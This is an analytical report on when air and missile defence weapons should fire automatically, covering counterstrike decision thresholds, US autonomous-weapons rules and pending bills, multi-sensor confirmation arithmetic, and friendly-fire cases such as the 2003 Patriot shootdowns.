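Most of the work can be automated even when a person decides whether to fire. Software can calculate the launch point, choose a weapon, compute its aim and check for known hospitals or friendly troops while the person looks at the evidence. Drones can follow a launcher after it leaves the launch point. But these preparations must not themselves determine whether to fire, as they did in the F/A-18 shootdown.

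Automation also adds less to a counterstrike than to an interception. Suppose an automatic counterstrike would destroy a launcher 60 per cent of the time and a confirmed one 30 per cent, and that the person confirming always spots a false trigger, an assumption that favours confirmation. Automation then raises the chance of destroying the launcher by only 30 percentage points. If *M* is the harm the launcher would go on to do, and *F* the harm of striking someone innocent, firing automatically is better only when the probability *p* that the strike is deserved exceeds *F* / (*F* + 0.3*M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an interception that would come too late if anyone waited. The 76 per cent in the earlier example is well above the threshold for an automatic interception but just below the one for an automatic counterstrike.

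These numbers can also favour automatic fire. Two armies already exchanging artillery fire across a front line know who is shooting, and few civilians may remain near the guns. In that case *p* is high and *F* is low, so the case for a fast, nearly automatic counterstrike is much stronger. The split matters most before a war or at its edges, where a counterstrike could begin or widen the fighting.

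A more serious objection is that a defender who only intercepts will eventually run out of interceptors. In the example, the defence can use 20 in one raid, so a stock of 100 lasts for five such raids. Attackers can deplete the stock faster by adding cheap drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* counts about 5,300 attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones per missile.

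The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concludes that American operations in 2026 exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". The bill would provide $32 billion for additional defensive interceptors, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to buy more low-cost munitions and to run a pilot programme on air defence interceptors.

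A second raid shows how much the shortage matters. Suppose four launchers each fired four of the 16 missiles, and any that survive will reload and fire four more each.

| Counterstrike after the first raid | Missiles in the second raid | Leakers with 20 interceptors | Leakers with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, destroys 60% of launchers | 6.4 | 0.02 | 6.4 |
| Confirmed by a person, destroys 30% | 11.2 | 0.17 | 11.2 |

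All these figures are averages, and the launcher losses are assumptions. Waiting for a person lets through about 0.15 extra missiles in the second raid while the defence has interceptors, and 4.8 once it has none.

A defender may have to attack launchers, as the objection says, but that doesn't show that software should make the decision. Interceptor stocks fall over days or weeks, and commanders can see them falling, so they have time to authorise a campaign against launchers, approve particular areas in advance or keep a person ready to confirm strikes quickly. An empty magazine makes each minute spent on confirmation more dangerous, but commanders should try shortening confirmation before removing it. False triggers also use up interceptors. A single false engagement that fired 20 would use a fifth of the stock in the example, which could be what a provocateur wants.

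### Automatic retaliation and Perimeter

A third argument for automatic counterstrikes is deterrence. An attacker who knows that retaliation will come without hesitation has less hope of getting away with an attack. But a person who reliably confirms a strike within minutes provides almost the same threat. Automatic retaliation also can't deter a third party who wants it to happen, and he can learn from the threat how to trigger it.

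The argument is strongest where the first attack might kill everyone with the authority to respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation and put it on duty in the 1980s. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war on its own, but Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket forces officer who worked on it, described it differently.

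According to Yarynich, the system normally lay half dormant, and a senior official would switch it on in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, using seismic, radiation and pressure sensors. If it found them, it would check whether links to the General Staff still worked. If they did not, it would pass launch authority to the duty officers in a protected bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

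On this account, people had to switch the system on and decide whether to launch. Soviet designers reportedly considered and rejected a version without the bunker crew. Public knowledge of the system comes largely from a few retired insiders, and Russia has published little about how it works today, so it is uncertain how free the crew would be to refuse.

Yarynich also saw Perimeter as a way to avoid a hasty launch. A leader who trusted that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait out a doubtful warning. Schelling made the same point about forces that survive a first strike. Automation at higher levels of escalation can therefore sometimes give people more time. But the last decision would fall to a few officers who were cut off from their superiors and knew little beyond what the system's sensors had reported.

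### What the American rules exempt

The main American rules on automatic fire are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose targets and fire on them without further human input. Systems in automatic mode count as autonomous even when an operator can override them. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen.

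The directive allows autonomous weapons but normally requires senior officials to approve them twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering must also give the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

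Four kinds of use are exempt from this senior review, and they match the lower part of the ladder fairly well:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" in local defence of staffed installations or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels without crews
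- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, which would include many jammers

The exemption for local defence covers most of what a Patriot battery or a ship's gun does in automatic mode. It applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so it excludes weapons that select people as targets. It also excludes automatic strikes on launch sites, because they don't intercept anything. Such a weapon would be allowed only if senior officials approved it.

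Exempt weapons must also still meet the Department of Defense's other requirements, including realistic tests against opponents who adapt and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engagements must stay within the time and area that commanders intended, or the system must stop or get operator input. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding, and commanders may not use it outside the exemption without approval.

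Several of these limits are loose. The directive's glossary does not define local defence, a time-critical attack or a saturation attack. A cruise missile with a time budget of 112 seconds surely counts as time-critical, but a single slow drone with a budget of 360 seconds might not. The exemption also does not depend on whose airspace the interception happens in.

Supervision may also achieve little in a saturation attack. The directive defines a supervised system as one whose operators can step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the example raid, four channels, each with a 20-second firing cycle, start an engagement every five seconds on average. At that pace, an operator could halt the whole defence but could hardly judge each target.

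The exemption for defending vehicles without crews is broader than the one for defending people. As worded, it requires neither a time-critical attack nor an interception, so an unmanned vessel that automatically fired back at a missile's launcher could arguably qualify. Losing the vessel would kill nobody, so *M*, in the notation used earlier, is small. That is a reason for more caution about firing, but the rule allows less caution. A designer who wants to keep interception and counterstrike separate can't rely on the exemption alone.

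The directive's definition of an unintended engagement also has a gap. It covers force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, but a commander who orders automatic fire on any launch point does intend to hit whatever is there. If a third party chose the launch point, the strike could be disastrous without clearly meeting the definition. However, the directive's definition of failure expressly includes spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions, so designers do have to consider deliberate deception. The directive adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", which is the always/never dilemma in brief.

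Finally, in cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review altogether.

### The revision and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so we don't know what the revision would change, and the 2023 text remains the latest public version. An unpublished version could exist, but the law would require the Pentagon to brief the defence committees of Congress on it within 30 days.

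The Pentagon's other decisions suggest a preference for speed. A January strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth included the phrase "speed wins" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). In November he reissued guidance meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists near-term milestones, including a commander's nomination and talks with Congress, but no new directive.

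In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of revising its autonomous weapons policy if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He argued that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead a host country to withdraw American basing or overflight rights, which gives foreign adversaries a reason to trigger one deliberately. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* quotes the passage. An adversary would need to provoke only one mistaken shot at an ally, which is much easier than starting a war.

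Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions. CSIS wants the term "autonomous weapon system" to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because officials still tend to apply it to the drone or missile that strikes. CSIS expects such software to eventually run both offence and defence.

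If one network controls both interceptors and strike missiles, it could launch a counterstrike automatically even though no single missile selects its own target. The network's permissions therefore have to allow automatic orders to interceptor launchers against incoming missiles, but require a person to authorise any order to a strike weapon. Permissions should also depend on the target, because some missiles can hit both aircraft and ships.

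Congress has so far concentrated on making the Pentagon report what it does. Basumallik and colleagues trace a series of requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy law:

| Fiscal year | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive |
| 2025 | Report every year until the end of 2029 on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including waivers |
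| 2026 | Notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, with its reasons, the weapon concerned and the expected duration |

The 2026 notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues propose a further notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected, because an open-ended waiver could otherwise go unnoticed. These rules let Congress find out afterwards that officials skipped the review, but they don't stop a weapon from entering service.

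The proposals for fiscal 2027 go further. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive. The revision would have to sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and "operational consequence", and set "realistic and combat-effective requirements" for operators to intervene. The Pentagon could use the consequence category to set stricter rules for counterstrikes than for interceptions, but the bill would not require it to. The bill also calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after material software changes. A later House version quoted by Basumallik and colleagues adds procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

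The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the existing review into law and require human supervision, a means to stop an engagement and fail-safes that return control to people. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would be responsible for testing. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate version doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be allowed.

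The Senate version would flatly prohibit autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would rule out an American version of Perimeter that had no human crew. It would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Automatic conventional counterstrikes would have to meet the general standards on judgement and supervision.

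At the lower end of the ladder, the House Armed Services Committee proposed that the Army set standards for networked weapons that autonomously shoot down small drones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated 8 December, has a section with the same title as the committee's proposal.

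## Requiring different kinds of sensors to agree

Even when software is allowed to intercept automatically, it needs a standard of evidence for firing, which a single sensor often can't meet. In 2003, radar interference caused a Patriot unit to detect a ballistic missile that did not exist. The usual protection against such errors is to have a second source confirm the detection. This works best when the two sources rely on different physical effects, because whatever causes a false reading in one is then less likely to cause one in the other. Specialists in missile warning call the use of two such sources dual phenomenology. According to War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, the United States uses it to clarify warnings of nuclear attack.

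### How American missile warning works

A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, describes the procedure in some detail. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, summarises the censored version his institute obtained under freedom of information law. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but he thinks the main design still holds.

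Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile launch, from the heat of the rocket's exhaust. Software and operators have to separate this signal from the aurora, solar glare and other interference. They then use the missile's position and direction to judge whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and pass the result to command centres. Ground radars, in Greenland, Alaska or Britain for example, can detect the missile itself once it climbs above their horizon. Solar glare can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't return a radar echo. The head of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, assesses whether North America is under attack.

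The instruction also calls for two satellites to view the same area from different angles. This locates a missile in three dimensions and helps identify a reflection that only one satellite can see. But both satellites measure heat, so their agreement does not count as dual phenomenology.

Operators who send warnings of regional missile attacks must take two separate actions to release each message, such as pressing the release button twice. This guards against a slip of the hand but not a mistaken belief, because the same person takes both actions. A site commander may also drop the requirement in a crisis.

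Regional warning follows a different policy from warning of an attack on North America. Shorter-range missiles arrive so quickly that commanders want the fastest possible report, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports", in the instruction's words. That is sensible when a warning sends people to shelter. But Hayes notes that the same regional system supports interception and attacks on launchers, and that its ground stations can feed warnings straight into Link 16, a data network that connects weapons and sensors. An automatic weapon connected to that feed would act on warnings whose error rate was chosen for sheltering people.

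### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. On 3 June 1980, American displays showed changing numbers of incoming missiles, and engineers traced the fault to a failed chip in communications equipment. In both cases, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. The sensors had worked properly, and the errors arose in the equipment that handled their data.

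On 26 September 1983, Soviet infrared satellites registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Soviet ground radars detected no missiles.

A rule requiring infrared and radar to agree would have stopped the 1983 alarm but might not have stopped the other two. If both sensors send their data through the same computer, a fault in that computer can produce two false detections as easily as one. The sensors need separate paths to whoever makes the decision, or at least someone must be able to read each sensor directly, as the American officers did.

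A 1985 study that Hayes cites counted the conferences at which American officers discussed missile events. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the number of routine conferences more than doubled, and the number held to evaluate a possible threat increased fourfold. Only six events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference.

### What is known of China's safeguards

China has built large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require both to agree before launching a nuclear counterstrike. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that it probably has no such requirement, though not with high confidence. They find that Chinese military researchers stress fast reaction and mostly propose technical remedies for false alarms. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on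 AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack.

There is some evidence on the other side. An article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation, and in 2024 President Xi affirmed with President Biden that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions. Neither shows a requirement that two kinds of sensors agree. The absence of launch rules from engineering journals is also weak evidence, because a government would be unlikely to publish them there.

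For a weapon designer, the more useful part of the analysis concerns data fusion, in which software combines measurements from several sensors into one score. Fusion reduces noise and keeps working if a sensor fails. But the fused score can cross the firing threshold because one sensor reports a detection with very high confidence, even if the other has detected nothing, and an operator who sees only the score can't tell that the sensors disagree. Richter and Tom would regard separate assessments for each type of sensor as a sign that China practises dual phenomenology. An air defence system could use the fused track to aim and the separate assessments to decide whether to fire.

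### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of days and detect 95 per cent of real attacks. If both must agree and their errors are independent, false alarms fall from one every 100 days to one in about 27 years (0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent of days). However, the pair detects only about 90 per cent of real attacks (0.95 × 0.95). According to War on the Rocks, ground software in the system that detects nuclear explosions may withhold a report until several sensors agree, and insiders call the resulting loss of detection "the silent sensor syndrome".

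Adding a third sensor recovers most of the lost detections. If any two of the three must agree, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.03 per cent of days.

Real sensors rarely fail independently. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, and a tenth of those alarms have a common cause that triggers both sensors at once. The common cause produces a joint false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days, and independent errors coincide on 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008 per cent. The two-sensor rate is therefore about 0.11 per cent, roughly 11 times the rate if all errors were independent.

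How far anyone should trust an alarm also depends on how often attacks happen. If *r* is the chance of a real attack on a given day, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

With a real attack on one day in 1,000, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | False alarms (share of days) | Attacks detected | Chance an alarm is right |
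|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 95% | 9% |
| Either of two | 2% | 99.8% | 5% |
| Both of two, independent | 0.01% | 90% | 90% |
| Any two of three, independent | 0.03% | 99% | 77% |
| Both of two, with common cause | 0.11% | 90% | 46% |
| Any two of three, with common cause | 0.12% | 99% | 44% |

When the sensors share a cause of false alarms, the third sensor improves detection but does not reduce false alarms. Even requiring all three to agree could not bring the false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. A designer with money for one more sensor should therefore buy one with different weaknesses, even if it is less accurate on its own.

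When a mistaken shot would be nine times as bad as a missed attack, the first section's threshold for firing is 90 per cent. Two independent sensors barely reach it, and two whose errors share a common cause fall far short. When a missed attack would be four times as bad as a mistaken shot, the threshold is 20 per cent, which both pairs exceed but a single sensor does not.

The result changes in wartime. With a real attack every second day, one sensor's alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time, and requiring a second sensor to agree would mainly cause real attacks to be missed. There is still reason to keep the requirement, because a battery has to judge each track, and a high chance of an attack today doesn't make a particular track hostile. Friendly aircraft may be in the air during the same raid, as the Il-20 was off Latakia.

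A provocateur tries to mislead both sensors at once, giving their errors a common cause. Suppose provocations are as frequent as real attacks, each occurring on one day in 1,000, and half of them mislead both sensors, which are otherwise independent. The chance that an alarm is right then falls from 90 to 60 per cent. If the sensors are so different that only one provocation in ten misleads both, the chance falls only to 82 per cent.

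But an attacker doesn't need to deceive the sensors if he can insert false data downstream of them. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, warn that a terrorist group or a lesser power could do this to nuclear warning systems to start a catalytic war. They propose letting a president order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. They concede that this plan could be vulnerable to a convincing false signal across several systems, followed by a disruption of communications.

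Requiring two sensors to agree also helps a genuine attacker, who can stop the defence from firing by blinding either one, while a provocateur has to mislead both. If either sensor alone can trigger fire, the attacker has to blind both and the provocateur has to mislead only one. Under a two-of-three rule, either adversary has to defeat two sensors.

### Sources of agreement in air defence

Infrared satellites help less against aircraft and cruise missiles than against ballistic missiles because, as Richter and Tom point out, aircraft and cruise missiles give off far less heat than a large rocket. An air-defence battery therefore needs another source to corroborate what it detects.

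An air-defense system's software usually starts identifying a target from its flight profile: its speed, height, course and rate of climb or descent. In most cases, this can distinguish a ballistic missile from an airliner. However, the profile comes from the same radar as the track, so it can't serve as a second source. A jet descending to land may also resemble a missile diving at a radar.

A correct transponder reply to the battery's coded identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. If one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply and enemy missiles never do, silence multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 20. If half of friendly aircraft fail to reply, silence only doubles those odds. A broken transponder, a missing code and an enemy missile all produce silence, so a designer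 should not count silence as agreement from a second sensor.

Tracks shared by other radars can corroborate a detection even though they rely on the same physical effect, because interference near one radar may not reach another 50 km away. The software must match the tracks correctly and identify which sensor produced each one. Otherwise, a battery could receive its own track back through the network and treat it as confirmation. Duplicate reports are also a problem in missile warning. Hayes describes equipment that deletes the second copy of any message sent over two routes, and the American instruction counts it as an error to report one missile under two track numbers, which would give one detection two votes under a voting rule.

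Cameras come closer to true dual phenomenology because visible-light or infrared images can show a target's shape or engine heat, which a radar track may not reveal. But cloud, fog and dust reduce a camera's range, and low-flying missiles leave little time to use it. Suppose a camera at the defended site can identify a cruise missile at 10 km. In the example raid, the missiles reach that distance 80 seconds after the radar first detects them, leaving time for one firing cycle, and an average of 12.8 of the 16 get through. Sixteen drones flying at 50 metres per second, which the radar first detects at 20 km, would take 200 seconds to come within the camera's range. The defence would then still have 160 seconds, or eight cycles and 32 shots, enough to stop nearly all of them. Requiring camera confirmation therefore leaves enough time to stop slow drones but lets most cruise missiles through,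 unless the cameras are well forward of the site.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Tornado that Patriot destroyed was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet. The battery's software displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the radar. The crew interrogated the track, received no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

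The rule already required both a matching flight profile and no IFF reply, but neither was strong evidence that the target was a missile. The manufacturer or the Army (the British summary does not say which) had based the profile on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and it was so broad that a jet coming in to land fitted it. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

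The silence probably came from a fault in the Tornado. Ground crew had tested its encrypted reply, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted reply called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, which the board counted as another contributory factor. Loading them might not have helped, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

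The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The crew also had no alternative means of identification if the primary one failed, although *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) lists one among the basic requirements for such a system.

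*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on a transponder failure and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting, but it also blamed the classification criteria, training, aircraft routes and several other factors. Its longer list is more useful to a designer, because transponders will sometimes fail, and a weapon that treats each failure as a sign of hostility will eventually shoot down another friendly aircraft.

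The second shootdown, of the US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, has two incompatible explanations. In Hawley's account, interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor's seeker then happened to find the aircraft. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations, says that Patriot was tracking the aircraft itself and misclassified it as a ballistic missile. An American radar aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot did not match that report to its own track and listed the jet as unknown. CNA also says that the operator did not examine the track information before ordering the launchers to operate.

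Requiring confirmation from another sensor would probably have prevented the shooting under either explanation. If there was no missile, a second radar some distance away should not have detected one. If what appeared to be a missile was really the F/A-18, the radar aircraft's report should have blocked the shot. Better filtering of interference would address the first problem, and better matching of tracks would address the second.

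However, the second source would have had to be something other than another Patriot battery. A December 2004 article by Thomas Ricks, reposted by the AI Incident Database, reports that a military investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and the same software can make the same mistake, so their agreement may add very little evidence that they are right.

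The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and naval air defences were too weak for them to match their tracks reliably, and that a largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft.

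According to the Defense Science Board report, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shots were rare relative to sorties, at about one for every 20,000, but they mattered because they made up two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. If a hypothetical independent second source wrongly confirmed one false track in ten and missed 5 per cent of real missiles, requiring its agreement would have reduced the expected number of mistaken shots from two to 0.2. It would also have blocked an average of 0.45 of the nine justified engagements. Chemical warheads were a real concern at the time, so even that loss would have mattered.

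Both inquiries recommended better evidence as well as more care in using it. The British board and the commander who reviewed its report called for:

- an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off
- a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure
- closer coordination between the people who plan air routes and those who run operations

The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, a better shared air picture, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's main actions. Safe corridors help even when a transponder fails, because an aircraft's presence in one is evidence that it is friendly. However, an enemy who learns where the corridors are could also use them.

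### Shootdowns since 2024

More recent cases show that misidentification remains common, but they provide much less evidence about automation. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea with an SM-2 missile. The Navy's investigation found that the ship had misidentified the aircraft, and officials called the loss preventable despite months of missile and drone threats from Yemen's Houthi movement, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic, and a near miss with a second jet. Both people and software misidentify aircraft, so these findings don't show that the Gettysburg fired automatically.

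The cause of the Kuwaiti shootdowns in March 2026 is less certain. American and Kuwaiti officials acknowledged that friendly fire had brought down the three F-15Es, but gave no details pending an investigation. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) attributed the incident to Kuwaiti friendly fire, also based on unnamed sources. No inquiry appears to have published a finding on which weapon shot down the jets.

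If a Patriot fired, investigators would need to establish what mode it was in, how it classified the jets and whether it received IFF replies. If a fighter pilot fired, the case is weak evidence about automatic ground defences, and the magazine's argument about AI loses its main example.

Poor sharing of tracks could have contributed in either case. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a commentary on the American campaign against Iran, argues that each partner's defences worked mostly from its own air picture. If so, this was the weakness the Defense Science Board found in 2003, but between countries. The commentary is about the whole coalition, so it can't establish what the Kuwaiti crew saw.

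The investigation into the F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 has barely begun. Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that, in US Central Command's preliminary assessment, the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. An unnamed official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the aircraft directly. Iran's armed forces said another F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, but an Iranian news agency gave a different account. Central Command has not explained what misled the other crew, and there is no evidence so far that automation did.

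The Pentagon now intends to replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for all such cases, according to Toropin. The new phrase covers false tracks, transponder faults and pilots' mistakes alike, so investigators will still need to determine which occurred before anyone can choose a remedy.

### What corroboration costs

The most visible drawback of requiring agreement is delay. In the example raid, the defence loses nothing if the second sensor returns a result within 12 seconds, but it loses a whole firing cycle if the result takes 13. A designer can reduce the wait by having both sensors search all the time, rather than starting the second only after the first has found something.

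Missed detections let more missiles through even when checking for agreement takes no time. In the example raid so far, the radar was assumed to detect every missile, and an average of 0.7 got through. If a single sensor has a 95 per cent chance of detecting each missile, the average rises to 1.2. If two such sensors must agree, it rises to 1.8, because the defence never fires at missiles that either sensor misses. If any two of three must agree, it is 0.8. These figures treat misses as independent. If the sensors tend to miss the same missiles, requiring agreement lets fewer extra missiles through, because a single sensor would have missed many of them anyway.

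In March 2026, a drone strike killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba after radar and other defences failed to detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which cites an Army report obtained by the Associated Press. A rule requiring sensors to agree did not cause these deaths, but such a rule can leave people just as exposed when only one sensor detects a drone. An alarm that sends people to shelter should therefore need only one sensor, even if the guns need two.

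Repeated false alarms can also make operators distrust a working sensor. War on the Rocks warns that an enemy could deliberately trigger false alarms to make crews reluctant to report a real attack. Corroboration helps by filtering out many of those alarms, unless crews become so used to waiting for the second sensor that they stop acting on the first.

Finally, a distant second source depends on a link that an attacker can jam or destroy. The designer has to decide in advance what the weapon does when the link fails. If it holds fire, an attacker can cut the link and then launch missiles. If it goes back to firing on one sensor, a provocateur can cut the link and then mislead that sensor. The battery that shot down the Tornado was exposed to this second risk because it lacked the shared air picture but was still authorised to fire in self-defence.

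A compromise is to let an isolated weapon fire automatically only at tracks that few harmless objects resemble, such as a ballistic missile's steep path, and to require more evidence for anything that flies like an aircraft. That might have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, which was shot down when a battery fired at a supposed ballistic missile. Putting the second sensor beside the battery and connecting it by cable makes the link harder to cut, but the two sensors are then more likely to share a power supply, weather and interference.

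## Setting delays and hold-fire windows

During a hold-fire window, a weapon tracks an object but may not fire at it. The wait prevents a provoked engagement only if information that could change the decision arrives before the window closes. Otherwise, it only lets a real missile come closer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Waiting longer for a transponder reply would probably not have helped, because the transponder had most likely lost power.

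| What could arrive | How soon | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| A track from a second radar | Seconds, if that radar already covers the area | The same fault or deception may affect both radars |
| A transponder reply to a repeated signal | Seconds | A broken transponder never replies |
| A change of course | Tens of seconds | Cruise missiles and drones turn too |
| A call on a hotline | Minutes at best | The other side must know what happened and be willing to admit it |

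Airliners change course slowly. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second and banking at 25 degrees turns about one degree a second, so it needs half a minute to turn 30 degrees away from a defended site.

As before, *p* is the probability that the track is a real attack, and *M* and *F* are the harms of a missed attack and a mistaken shot. Let *q* be the chance that the wait reveals an innocent track as innocent, and *L* the added chance that a real missile gets through because of the wait. Waiting is then better than firing at once when

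(1 − *p*)*qF* > *pLM*

provided the new information never clears a real missile by mistake. If nothing useful can arrive, *q* is zero and no wait that lets more missiles through is worthwhile.

The right-hand side matters more where real attacks are common. The US Army command responsible for air defence in the Middle East shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts*. If a delay had caused the command to miss one in every hundred of these, 12 more would have got through.

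A designer also has to decide whether the weapon should fire or hold fire if the window ends with no new information. Firing means the window stops only the false triggers that are detected in time, while holding fire lets real missiles through whenever the expected information doesn't arrive.

### The latest safe firing time

The latest safe firing time is the last moment after detection at which a defence can open fire and still complete the firing cycles it wants to keep. With a time budget *B*, a firing cycle *C* and *n* cycles to keep, it is

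*T* = *B* − *nC*

In the example raid, the budget is 112 seconds and a cycle takes 20. The defence can wait 72 seconds (112 − 40) and still have time for two successive shots at a lone missile. By then the missile is 12 km away, and two shots that each hit 80 per cent of the time give a 96 per cent chance of stopping it.

Firing both interceptors at once takes only one cycle and extends the wait by 20 seconds, to 92 seconds. The chance of a hit stays at 96 per cent if the two shots are independent, but the defence always uses two interceptors, rather than an average of 1.2 when it fires the second only after a miss. The longer wait would give the camera in the previous section enough time to identify a cruise missile, which it could do 80 seconds after detection, too late for two successive shots.

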